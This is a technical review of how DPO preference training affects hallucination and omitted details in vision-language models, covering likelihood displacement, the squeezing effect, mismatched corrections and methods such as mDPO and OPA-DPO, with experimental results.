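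Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive where this leads if training runs to the minimum of the loss. They assume that the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, π<sub>w</sub> and π<sub>l</sub>. With the image added to their notation, the model that minimises the loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x, m) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x, m)}{\pi_l(y \mid x, m)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, m)$$

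With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. If "In the image" opens 90% of the preferred responses and 10% of the rejected ones, and nothing else separates them, the ratio is 9 for responses with the phrase and 1/9 for those without it. Training then multiplies the odds in favour of the phrase by 81<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>19</sup>, and the model would open nearly every answer this way, whatever the image. Real training stops far short of this minimum, and a correction isn't independent of the response it corrects, so the calculation indicates only the direction of the effect, not its size. Under the formula, "never" is also too strong, since a low reference probability doesn't keep a response out of the final model if the preferred data contain it much more often than the rejected data.

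One opening phrase lowers a pair's weight only slightly, but a style that runs through the whole text can lower it almost to zero. If each of 100 tokens in the preferred response gains 0.2 in log-probability because the model has learned GPT-4's style, and each of 100 tokens in the rejected response loses 0.2, the reward margin is 4 and the weight is 0.018. That weight applies to every token in the pair, including "frisbee", which the annotator wanted removed. The pair now contributes almost nothing to training, though the model may be as likely as before to invent a frisbee.

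This consequence follows from the form of the loss, but it is less clear how often it happens in practice. Zhao and colleagues' likelihood plots suggest that their original pairs contained such a cue, but don't show whether a model trained on those pairs would have relied on it.

### When the preferred response loses probability

The DPO loss can fall even while both responses lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They define it as a drop in the preferred responses' average log-probability from its level before training, even though the loss has fallen. Because probabilities sum to one, other responses must gain probability. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

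Training a model to prefer one response over another can make the preferred response less likely, even when the training data is a single prompt. In one experiment, each prompt asked a text-only model whether it agreed with a statement, and each response was a single word. After the small model OLMo-1B was trained on one prompt to prefer "No" over "Never", its probability of answering "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while variants of "Yes" became more likely. These figures are averages over ten runs, using the largest drop in each run.

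This happens because a model scores each candidate word by multiplying an internal vector for the text so far with a vector for that word. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which cancels out whatever the two words have in common. For example, the word vectors might be (−1, 0.2) for "No", (−1.2, −0.5) for "Never" and (1, 0.2) for "Yes", where the first number roughly represents agreement. "No" minus "Never" is then (0.2, 0.7). Adding this to the internal vector changes the score of "No" by −0.06, of "Never" by −0.59 and of "Yes" by +0.34. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but only the score of "Yes" rises. Real training also adjusts the word vectors, which this example leaves out.

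For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors **h**, one for each position in a response:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} \mathbf{h}^{w}_{k},\; \sum_{k'} \mathbf{h}^{l}_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} \mathbf{h}^{w}_{k} \Big\|^2$$

The first term is large when the preferred and rejected responses produce similar vectors, and the second subtracts the similarity of the preferred response to itself. They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost, though at low scores they gained probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the losses.

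Their largest experiment complicates the case for on-policy data. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests and trained it to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. When they instead used responses written by various other models and labelled by people, the model became more likely to write the preferred responses, and the refusal rate didn't collapse. The model's own responses caused the collapse because the two in each pair were too similar. Keeping only the 5% of the model's own pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores also prevented it.

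A minimal correction to an image description, such as an RLHF-V annotator makes, keeps the preferred response close to what the model would write, but it also leaves the two responses very similar, which may cause displacement. This risk may be smaller than it sounds, because edit distance predicted displacement poorly in Razin and colleagues' tests. Also, the two halves of the gradient cancel exactly over any opening words the responses share, because the contexts are identical. Displacement can only come from the words after the first difference, where the same word follows different text.

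### Rejected responses the model wouldn't write

An improbable rejected response can cause a related problem. Once the two responses have diverged, training lowers the probability of each rejected word in a context that the preferred response doesn't share. Under a softmax, lowering one word's probability raises each other word's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a model describing the park scene has four candidates for the next word, two of which name objects that aren't in the scene. The table shows how one gradient step of size 1 changes the scores.

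| Next word | Before | After lowering "frisbee" | After lowering "kite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| frisbee (the model's own error) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| backpack (in the image) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| bicycle (in the image) | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| kite (an error GPT-4V might insert) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Lowering the probability of "frisbee", the model's own error, makes the words for visible objects more likely. If training instead lowers "kite", which was already unlikely, it frees almost no probability, but "frisbee" becomes more likely and the words for visible objects less likely. *MaPPO* (2025) describes this pattern, called the squeezing effect, as DPO taking probability from every response except the one the model is most confident in. The effect is a reason to worry about data like POVID's, where GPT-4V guesses what a model would get wrong.

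According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), squeezing helps explain why on-policy DPO often does better, since the model tends to have high confidence in rejected responses that it generated itself. In the same work, making rejected responses more probable before DPO slowed the model's later loss of confidence in other responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to vision-language models and attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks well below the preferred ones. The shrinking weight should suppress the gradient from these responses, but the analysis finds that it often doesn't suppress it enough.

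*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurements in vision-language models. The experiments used InternVL3-Instruct models, which had not been through preference training, and about 320,000 preference pairs. For captions, GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, often with the image removed or by continuing part of the preferred text. Under standard DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose at first and then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to about −25.

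An implicit reward of +2 with β at 0.1 means that the preferred responses ended with log-probabilities about 20 units higher than under the reference model, so Huang and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a collapse of both likelihoods. The preferred responses lost part of an earlier gain, which isn't displacement under Razin and colleagues' definition. The result also shows that DPO can raise the probability of preferred responses in a data set where a stronger model wrote many of them. But some pairs came from other sources, including multiple-choice answers sampled and checked by rule, and the average doesn't separate these from the captions.

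Their remedy, asymmetric constrained preference optimization (ACPO), multiplies the rejected reward by a factor α:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_w - \alpha\, r_l\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{r_w - \delta\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)}{r_l}$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response and δ is 0.1. The method keeps α between 0 and 1 and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. For two 100-token responses, the target margin is 20. If the preferred reward is 10 and the rejected reward is −20, then α is 0.5, which halves the gradient on the rejected response. With ACPO, the preferred reward stayed near +10 and the rejected reward settled near −20.

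On POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether objects are present, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 before training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO. These results are consistent with the claim that making preferred responses less likely increases hallucination, but they don't isolate that cause. For long captions, DPO's weight is already about two in a billion at a margin of 20, so weakening the update at that point can hardly matter. The benefit may come from shorter answers, whose targets are much lower. The data set is private, which makes the result hard to check.

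### Evidence from text-only models

Studies of text-only models offer more controlled comparisons of on-policy and outside data. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) built tasks in which they controlled how likely the model was to write the best answers at the start of training. One task rewarded the shortest responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, and another rewarded responses of average length. They also varied how often they sampled fresh responses from the model during training. Fresh samples clearly helped when the best answers were initially improbable, and a version of DPO that trained on them also beat ordinary DPO in that setting. They made little difference when the best answers were already likely.

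This supports on-policy sampling, but it doesn't show that DPO can't learn from improbable text. In a third task, Tajwar and colleagues skewed the preference data toward short responses, so it overlapped little with what the reference model wrote. Ordinary DPO on this fixed data still moved the model a long way toward the better answers, further than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses did.

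Tajwar and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of preferred responses on more realistic data. With a small model, Pythia-1.4B, and the AlpacaFarm data set, both preferred and rejected responses became less likely. With Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, whose responses come from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the preferred responses became more likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the greater difference in meaning between the preferred and rejected responses. But Mistral-7B is also larger, and earlier fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses had probably made such text more familiar to it, so we can't tell from this comparison which factor mattered most.

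Pan and colleagues put more emphasis on the quality of the preferred response. They collected five responses to each prompt, mostly from other models, and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of these responses. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the model's answers with a baseline's. The model scored 12.7% before DPO.

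| Change to the UltraFeedback pairs | Win rate before the change | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response from low to best quality, rejected response always the worst | 25.8% | 36.5% |
| Rejected response from worst to high quality, preferred response always the best | 36.5% | 33.6% |
| 10% on-policy data added, good preferred responses | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| 10% on-policy data added, poor preferred responses | 25.8% | 27.7% |

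Improving the preferred responses produced the largest gain. Adding on-policy data also helped, but much less when the preferred responses were poor, and raising its share to 20% didn't help further. Adding 10% on-policy data to the data with good preferred responses lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, from 58.6% to 56.7%. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) similarly finds that the preferred half of the DPO loss contributes most to moving a model toward its training targets, while the rejected half's effect on win rates is unclear.

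Pan and colleagues also studied a case close to expert correction, in which the preferred responses are fixed and come from outside the model, while the model generates the rejected responses during training. They show that for small β, DPO in this case approximates supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, with a penalty for drift. The two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8% in their test on UltraFeedback. The proof again assumes that the two responses are independent, but a minimal correction copies most of the text it replaces.

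None of these experiments measured how unlikely the model being trained was to write the preferred responses, so they compare the effects of a response's quality and its source but don't isolate the effect of distributional mismatch. They also scored chat answers, where the text contains everything the model needs to understand the request, so a better-written answer is usually a better target. But a more accurate image description from GPT-4V may depend on details that the trained model's encoder has lost, in which case it isn't necessarily a better target.

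## How the mismatch can make a model miss image details

Suppose LLaVA-1.5 describes the park photograph from the earlier examples as "A dog jumps for a frisbee beside a person on a bench. A bicycle leans against the bench." An outside annotator replaces this with "A dog stands beside a person on a bench, with a backpack and a small bottle next to them. A bicycle leans against the bench, and a traffic light is visible in the distance." The correction removes a false statement and adds three details the model left out. After training on thousands of such pairs, the model may still fail to mention bottles and traffic lights. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some supported by experiments and others by little more than argument.

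### Details the model can't make out

If the encoder loses the bottle when the image shrinks, the model receives the same image vectors whether or not there is a bottle on the bench. Training still raises the probability of "bottle" at that point in the caption, but only by tying the word to things the model does register, such as the bench, the backpack and the preceding words.

Suppose 30% of the training photographs of park benches contain a bottle, always too small for the encoder to detect, and the captions mention every one. A model that fits these captions as well as possible assigns a 30% probability to mentioning a bottle in every such scene. If it samples from its probabilities, 70% of the bottles it mentions won't exist, and it will omit 70% of the real ones. If it always picks the most probable continuation, it will never mention a bottle. The same gap in perception can therefore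 produce hallucinations or omissions, depending on how the model generates text. DPO doesn't train the model to match these frequencies, but it doesn't give the model any more visual evidence either.

*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with supervised fine-tuning on DOCCI, a set of photographs with long captions written by people. A language model turned each caption into questions that the caption answers. The vision-language model then answered each question several times, and if more than 20% of its answers were wrong, the researchers treated the detail the question asked about as unknown to the model. Google's Gemini rewrote the caption to remove or generalise the unknown details, for example by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles". For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this shortened the average caption from 122 words to 81. Only about half of the unknown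 details were the same for all three models in the study, so each model needs its own version of the captions.

Human annotators checked captions for 20 images per model. They judged 33.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's statements false after fine-tuning on the original captions, and 17.1% after fine-tuning on the adapted ones. But the model trained on the adapted captions also covered fewer of the details in the reference descriptions, 31.8% instead of 48.1%.

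Yanuka and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which they removed details at random, regardless of what the model knew. The results make it less clear why false statements decreased. The table gives their automatic scores, which are higher for false statements than the human scores.

| Captions used for fine-tuning | False statements | Reference details covered | Words per output caption |
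|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.2% | 33.7% | 109 |
| Random details removed | 34.7% | 23.9% | 55 |
| Unknown details removed | 33.7% | 25.8% | 55 |

Random removal achieved 12.5 points of the 13.5-point reduction. It must have removed some unknown details too, so the comparison understates their importance. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from training on less detailed captions. The remaining 1-point difference suggests that unknown details are harmful, as Yanuka and colleagues conclude, but it is small.

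Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, trace hallucinations to when the model stops writing. A model ends its response by producing a special end token, and ordinary training lowers the probability of that token wherever a training caption continues. If the caption continues with things the model can't see, the model learns to keep writing when it would otherwise have stopped.

One experiment tested whether a model's decision to stop writing depends on the image. The researchers gave LLaVA-1.5-7B existing captions and measured the probability of the end token after each sentence. Adding noise to the image made the model more likely to stop. Joining an unrelated picture to the image, or hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption, made it less likely to stop. This suggests that the model compares the text so far with the image.

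They then scored LLaVA's training examples by their effect on stopping. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that a reference model gives the end token at position *i*, the score is

$$S = -\sum_{i:\,y_i \neq \mathrm{end}} \log(1-p_i) \;+\; \sum_{i:\,y_i = \mathrm{end}} \log p_i$$

The first sum is large when the text continues where the model would have stopped. Continuing where *p*<sub>i</sub> is 0.9 adds 2.3, compared with 0.1 where *p*<sub>i</sub> is 0.1. The second sum lowers the score when the text ends where the model would have continued, because the example then teaches the model to stop. Yue and colleagues removed 20% of the examples in different ways and trained the original LLaVA-7B on the rest.

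| Examples removed | Average output length | Captions with an absent object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 35.4% | 64.8% |
| Highest scores | 45.5 | 27.0% | 58.9% |
| Random | 68.9 | 35.5% | 61.9% |
| Lowest scores | 100.6 | 46.6% | 68.6% |

The average length of the training examples barely changed, falling from 178 to 168 when the highest-scoring examples were removed and to 177 when the lowest-scoring ones were removed. The experiment therefore shows that training can change how long a model writes and how much it hallucinates by affecting its decision to stop. It supports the explanation about invisible details only indirectly, because the score measures stopping, not whether the model could see what the text described.

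Both studies also count against the claim that excess detail makes a model omit things. In each, models trained on the more demanding data covered more of the image and made more false statements. Neither study used preference pairs, however. In DPO, a long preferred response would also train the model to keep writing, but a long rejected response would train it to stop sooner, so the outcome depends on which response is longer.

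### Details the model barely learns

The traffic light may be different. Suppose the image vectors do represent it, but LLaVA-1.5 rarely mentions distant objects in park scenes. The model could then learn something from the correction. But training applies one weight to the whole pair, including the words "traffic light", and that weight can shrink before the model becomes likely to produce those words.

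Heavily revised responses barely gained probability under DPO, which indirectly supports this explanation. Yang and colleagues averaged over every token in a response, so their measurement can't show what happened to the added details. Their coverage results are a rough test. If low probability were keeping details out, fine-tuning on the corrections before DPO should have helped the model mention more. That extra step nearly halved the seven-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate on AMBER, but coverage was 47.9% with it and 48.0% without it. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because GPT-4V was told to make minimal revisions to sentences with errors and may have added few new details for the model to learn.

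Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* that some attempts to focus training on the image make this problem worse. Several methods give more weight to tokens whose probabilities depend strongly on the image, as measured by the model being trained. They say this favours details the model already recognises. In their example, a picture contains men and ships. The model's prediction of "men" depends strongly on the image, so that word receives more weight, while "ships" receives little even though the model has more to learn about it.

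Their own method, UE-DPO, looks for words that the image supports too weakly:

$$u_t = z(\hat a_t) - z(a_t)$$

Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the token in the preferred response, *â*<sub>t</sub> is the token the model would choose if the image were noisy, and *z* is the model's raw score for each token when it sees the clear image. If the preferred token "light" scores 1 and the noisy-image choice "tree" scores 3, then *u*<sub>t</sub> is 2. UE-DPO puts more weight on tokens with a high *u*<sub>t</sub> if their scores also change little, or in the wrong direction, when the image becomes noisy.

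Yanuka and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite: they delete details that the model can't identify, while Zhang and colleagues train harder on them. Which is better depends on what the encoder has kept. More weight on "traffic light" could help the model connect the words with features it already has, but if the encoder has lost the bottle, more weight on "bottle" would only strengthen a guess. The formula can't distinguish these cases, since in both the model may assign a higher probability to the same wrong word whether the image is clear or noisy. Weighting by visual sensitivity should neglect difficult details, given how those weights work, but this still needs to be tested by measuring which details the model learns.

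### Pairs the model can rank without the image

The annotator's correction also differs from LLaVA-1.5's caption in style. If the model can lower the loss by learning that style, training should work about as well without the photographs.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, ran this test on Bunny-v1.0-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. They took 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, whose responses come from 12 models, and trained one version of Bunny with the images and another without them. They tested both on MMHalBench, which has 96 questions about images and uses GPT-4 to score the answers from 0 to 6. The version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

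This is direct evidence that the images contributed little to that benchmark score, but it doesn't show that outside writing was the reason. Training without images may have taught Bunny to give more cautious or better organised answers, which would also help when it sees an image at test time. Ordinary DPO had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement for the images to account for. Pairs written entirely by the target model may also contain cues in the text. Running the same test on such pairs would show whether the distributional mismatch makes the problem worse.

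To make the image matter, Wang and colleagues added a second loss that compares the same preferred response under two images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x, m)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x, m')}\right)$$

The image *m'* is a cropped version of *m*. Both sides of the comparison use the same response, so the model can't lower this loss by recognising a writing style. The full method, mDPO, also has a term that discourages the model from lowering the preferred response's probability. Bunny scored 2.96 with mDPO and 2.36 without the image loss. The largest improvement was on questions that assume something false about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. The 96 questions are split across eight categories, so this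 result is based on few examples.

Models trained to rely more on the image did not describe it more completely. On AMBER, Bunny's coverage was 74.1% after DPO and 67.4% after mDPO, while LLaVA-1.5-7B's was 55.1% after DPO and 52.4% after mDPO. When Yang and colleagues removed a similar image loss from their method, their seven-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47.9% to 50.7%, although 15.7% of its responses then got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence. These results suggest that image-blind training mainly causes the other kind of "overlooking", in which the model answers from language habits instead of the picture, and they don't support the idea that it causes omissions.

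Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, argue that contrasting images can create a new shortcut. Many methods generate the second image from a text description or retrieve it from a database, so it often differs in style, lighting or background, and the model can reject it without checking the detail that matters. An earlier result from Wang and colleagues fits this argument. Bunny's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.7% when the second image was an unrelated photograph and 27.0% when it was a crop.

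Deng and colleagues therefore edit one object, attribute or relationship in the original photograph and change the rest as little as possible. They also point out that the quantity *Z* no longer cancels when the images differ, and that the image loss omits the remaining term, β log[*Z*(*x*, *m*)/*Z*(*x*, *m'*)]. To fix this, they show the model both images at once and tell it which one to answer about. Both responses then share the same input, so *Z* cancels again.

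### Errors that aren't the model's own

Suppose GPT-4V now writes the rejected response by adding a kite to an accurate caption. LLaVA-1.5's own error, the frisbee, appears in neither response, so training doesn't directly make it less likely. Lowering the probability of "kite" could even make "frisbee" more likely and "backpack" less likely, as in the earlier squeezing example. The model would then keep its false statement and might also omit the visible backpack.

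Test results for POVID, whose first stage uses errors inserted by GPT-4V, partly fit this account. Yang and colleagues found that POVID lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER only from 34.7% to 34.3%. Lim and colleagues measured a fall from 32.5% to 31.5%. Most of the model's errors evidently remained, but these tests don't isolate the reason, because POVID's second stage also uses errors from the target model, and POVID's preferred responses come from data the model had already been trained on.

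Coverage changed by only 0.3 points in both tests, so there is no sign that POVID made the captions omit visible objects. There is indirect evidence that training on errors from another source leaves the model's own errors uncorrected, but only reasoning supports the further claim that this makes the model miss image details.

### Omissions that nobody marks

Some corrections still omit the missing details. An annotator who fixes only false statements might write, "A dog stands beside a person on a bench. A bicycle leans against the bench." Neither response then mentions the backpack, bottle or traffic light. The DPO loss compares only the words in the two responses, so this pair doesn't train the model to mention those objects.

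Automated checking often has the same limitation. Lim and colleagues' system extracts the objects, attributes and relationships from the model's response and checks each one against the image. It uses two object detectors for the objects, and two larger vision-language models when the detectors disagree. It doesn't check for objects that the response leaves out. In Yang and colleagues' method, GPT-4V scores each sentence in the response for hallucination, so it doesn't score missing details. Training then uses the scores to focus on the faulty sentences.

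Corrections can also teach the model to write less. If the annotator deletes an invented object without replacing it, the preferred response names fewer objects than the rejected one and often ends sooner. This difference recurs across many pairs, so the model can lower the loss by mentioning fewer objects, including ones that are in the image. This is plausible because the experiments on the end token show that training can shorten captions and lower coverage together.

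Lim and colleagues anticipated the problem and had the model add visual details after removing its errors. If their checking system found a new error in the expanded response, the model tried again, up to three times for the seven-billion-parameter version, and the researchers discarded examples that still failed. This procedure penalises a false addition but not a missing object, so it probably favours details that are easy to recognise. LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage still fell by about ten points after training.

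The procedures show that corrections often leave omissions unmarked. The evidence that this makes the trained model omit more details is indirect, because DPO and the other steps could also have made it mention fewer. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on corrections for the same images and responses, with the omitted details added to only one copy's corrections.

### Causes that need no mismatch

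LLaVA-1.5 leaves out about half of AMBER's annotated objects before any preference training, so mismatched preference pairs can't be the original cause. Image resolution and the encoder are obvious candidates. Yue and colleagues cite earlier research in which common encoders captured general features but captured fine details poorly. If a bottle disappears when the image is shrunk, the model can't see it, no matter who writes the training responses. Training the model on its own captions might stop it from guessing about the bottle, but wouldn't make the bottle visible to it.

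Language habits from pretraining could explain why a model omits objects that the encoder has kept. For example, it might leave out the traffic light if descriptions of parks rarely mention one. The model's denial that it saw a spoon in the earlier example fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Reference captions can also teach a model to leave things out. Yanuka and colleagues note that older data sets such as COCO often have brief captions with limited visual detail. In their random-removal experiment, they kept the same photographs and started from the same human captions, but removed details at random. This lowered the model's coverage from 33.7% to 23.9% and halved the length of its output. The result is better evidence for a cause of omissions than any of the experiments on mismatched preferences, although it comes from supervised fine-tuning.

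In *Visual Attention Never Fades*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose another cause, which arises while the model is writing. They had LLaVA-1.5 generate 3,000 captions and measured how it divided its attention between the image and the text. As a caption grew longer, the share of attention on the image fell sharply. In the examples they show, the remaining attention also shifted towards irrelevant parts of the picture. If the model describes prominent objects first, this could affect its description of a distant traffic light more than its description of the dog.

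Increasing attention to the whole image doesn't solve the problem. One existing method of this kind, PAI, raised the share of mentioned objects that were present from 84.7% to 90.6%, but lowered coverage from 79.5% to 72.4%. Jung and colleagues found that simple amplification kept the model's attention on much the same regions throughout the caption. Their alternative, SPARC, strengthens a part of the image only when the attention it receives rises well above its recent average:

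$$r_{i,j} = \frac{a_{i,j} - \tilde a_{i-1,j}}{\tilde a_{i-1,j}}$$

In this formula, *a*<sub>i,j</sub> is the attention to image vector *j* while the model writes token *i*, and *ã*<sub>i−1,j</sub> is a running average of earlier values. If attention rises from an average of 0.002 to 0.006, the score is 2, which exceeds LLaVA-1.5's threshold of 1.5. SPARC then multiplies that image vector's contribution by 1.1, and the increases accumulate as the caption continues.

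Without further training, SPARC raised the share of mentioned objects that were present to 87.7% and coverage to 80.0%. Coverage rose by only half a point, so fading attention may account for few of the omissions, or SPARC may correct only part of the problem. SPARC also improved a newer model, Qwen2-VL, but by less than it improved LLaVA-1.5. CLAIR uses GPT-4o to score a caption from 0 to 100 against a detailed reference. On one set of 400 images, SPARC raised Qwen2-VL's CLAIR score from 78.3 to 79.7 and LLaVA-1.5's from 56.4 to 61.5.

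## Methods that keep outside corrections and narrow the gap

A developer can keep accurate corrections from GPT-4V even if the target model would rarely write such text. Yang and colleagues' 2025 method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), keeps the corrections and changes the model before preference training starts.

### Fine-tuning on the corrections before DPO

The method begins with 4,800 images and prompts from RLAIF-V's data. The target model answers each prompt by sampling among its more probable tokens, so that its habitual errors appear. GPT-4V then receives the image, the prompt, the target model's response and a reference answer, which is the preferred, model-written response from RLAIF-V. GPT-4V is told that the reference answer may be incomplete or wrong.

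GPT-4V scores each sentence of the response from 1 (completely wrong or irrelevant) to 4 (accurate) and labels each error as a misreading of the image or a misuse of language. It then rewrites the faulty sentences with as few changes as possible. It may add missing information only if the response can't answer the question without it. For the park caption, GPT-4V would probably remove the frisbee and might well leave out the bottle. In their supplement, Yang and colleagues show an example in which GPT-4V's feedback contains hallucinations.

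Next, the researchers fine-tune the target model for two epochs on both the reference answers and the revised responses. They use LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, and apply it to both the image encoder and the language model. The resulting model, π<sub>OPA</sub>, is both the starting point and the new reference model for DPO. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues recommended much the same step for cases where the model that produced the preference data is unavailable.

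Preference training then runs for four epochs. Let *a* be the reference answer, *c* GPT-4V's correction, *o* the model's original response and *m'* a copy of the image with a random 30% of its pixels masked. With *r*(*y*, *m*) as β times the log-ratio of the trained model to π<sub>OPA</sub>, and leaving out some sentence weights, the loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{language}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(a,m)-r(o,m)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(c,m)-r(o,m)\big)$$

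$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(a,m)-r(a,m')\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(c,m)-r(c,m')\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(a,m)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(c,m)\big)$$

The language part is ordinary DPO with two preferred responses. The image part adapts mDPO's image loss. The anchor grows when a preferred response becomes less probable than it was under π<sub>OPA</sub>, which discourages likelihood displacement. The total loss is the sum of the language part, the anchor and 0.2 times the image part.

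Without the anchor, 6.7% of the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's descriptions on AMBER got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence, compared with 0.6% for the full method. Raising the image part's coefficient from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the hallucination rate from 11.6% to 9.3%, but 20.8% of the descriptions then got stuck, so a low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee usable text.

Yang and colleagues write that the sentence weights based on GPT-4V's scores concentrate training on the errors and their corrections, but the list in the supplement gives accurate sentences a weight of 2.5 and completely wrong ones 1.0. Either the list is reversed or training emphasised the sentences that needed no correction. The image part has its own weights, which triple the emphasis on sentences where the model misread the picture. Removing both sets of weights raised the AMBER hallucination rate by only one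 point.

### Separating better alignment from extra training

On the 200 heavily revised responses, OPA-DPO moved the seven-billion-parameter model an average of 0.371 nats per token away from the base model, compared with 0.039 for plain DPO. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the KL penalty keeps plain DPO from closing the gap.

But most of that distance was already there after fine-tuning, which started at a learning rate of 0.00002, twenty times the rate for DPO. The difference may therefore come from DPO's lower learning rate and not from the penalty.

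The main evidence for the method is a comparison with and without the fine-tuning step. With 4,800 samples, the full method reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER hallucination rate to 11.6%, compared with 22.6% without the step. On Object HalBench, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 13.0% with the step and 23.0% without it.

But the step is also extra supervised training on good answers, and by itself it lowered the AMBER rate to 23.2%. The table shows the same comparison for other models, including two versions of the newer LLaVA-OneVision, which the researchers trained on 2,400 samples.

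| AMBER hallucination rate | Before training | DPO only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7% | 22.6% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% | 27.5% | 21.4% | 12.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 73.3% | 68.3% | 32.7% | 25.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 73.7% | 71.2% | 53.1% | 39.9% |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO lowered the rate by 12.1 percentage points from the base model and by 11.6 points from the fine-tuned one, so the gains from the two kinds of training roughly added up. If fine-tuning works by making the corrections learnable, DPO should have achieved more after it than before it. On AMBER, DPO did remove a larger share of the remaining errors after fine-tuning (50% against 35%), but on Object HalBench it removed a slightly smaller share (54% against 59%).

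The other models support the explanation better. DPO lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's AMBER rate by 4.3 points without the fine-tuning step and by 8.6 points after it. For the smallest model, the reductions were 2.5 and 13.2 points. So fine-tuning probably helps DPO in some models, but the headline comparison of 11.6% with 22.6% overstates how much of the benefit comes from better-matched data. A cleaner test would fine-tune a second copy on equally accurate answers in the target model's own wording, then run the same DPO on both copies.

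Fine-tuning narrows the gap in both wording and content because it raises the probability of everything in the corrections, including GPT-4V's mistakes and details too small for the encoder to pick up. But it slightly widens the gap on the rejected side, because the rejected responses come from the model before fine-tuning and contain some errors that the fine-tuned model no longer makes. The full method also makes descriptions somewhat less complete.

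### Matching style and length within a pair

OPA-DPO keeps GPT-4V's text unchanged, so a pair can still contain a cue unrelated to the image. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (*VAPR*, 2025) tried to remove such cues when creating the pairs. They took 30,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data, kept each answer as the preferred response and had GPT-4o edit it to produce the rejected one.

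GPT-4o receives the question, the answer and the type of task, but not the image. It changes only the words that make the answer right or wrong, such as "four" to "six" in "There are four planes visible in the image." For colours, counts and captions, the prompt also lists substitutes that GPT-4o has used often, so that it doesn't keep repeating them. Otherwise, a model trained on the data could learn to reject a common wrong colour without using the image.

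The researchers used edit distance to compare the response pairs with those in earlier data sets. Edit distance is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one response in a pair into the other.

| Data set | Average edit distance (words) | Average length difference (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 |
| Calibrated Self-Rewarding | 97 | 27 |

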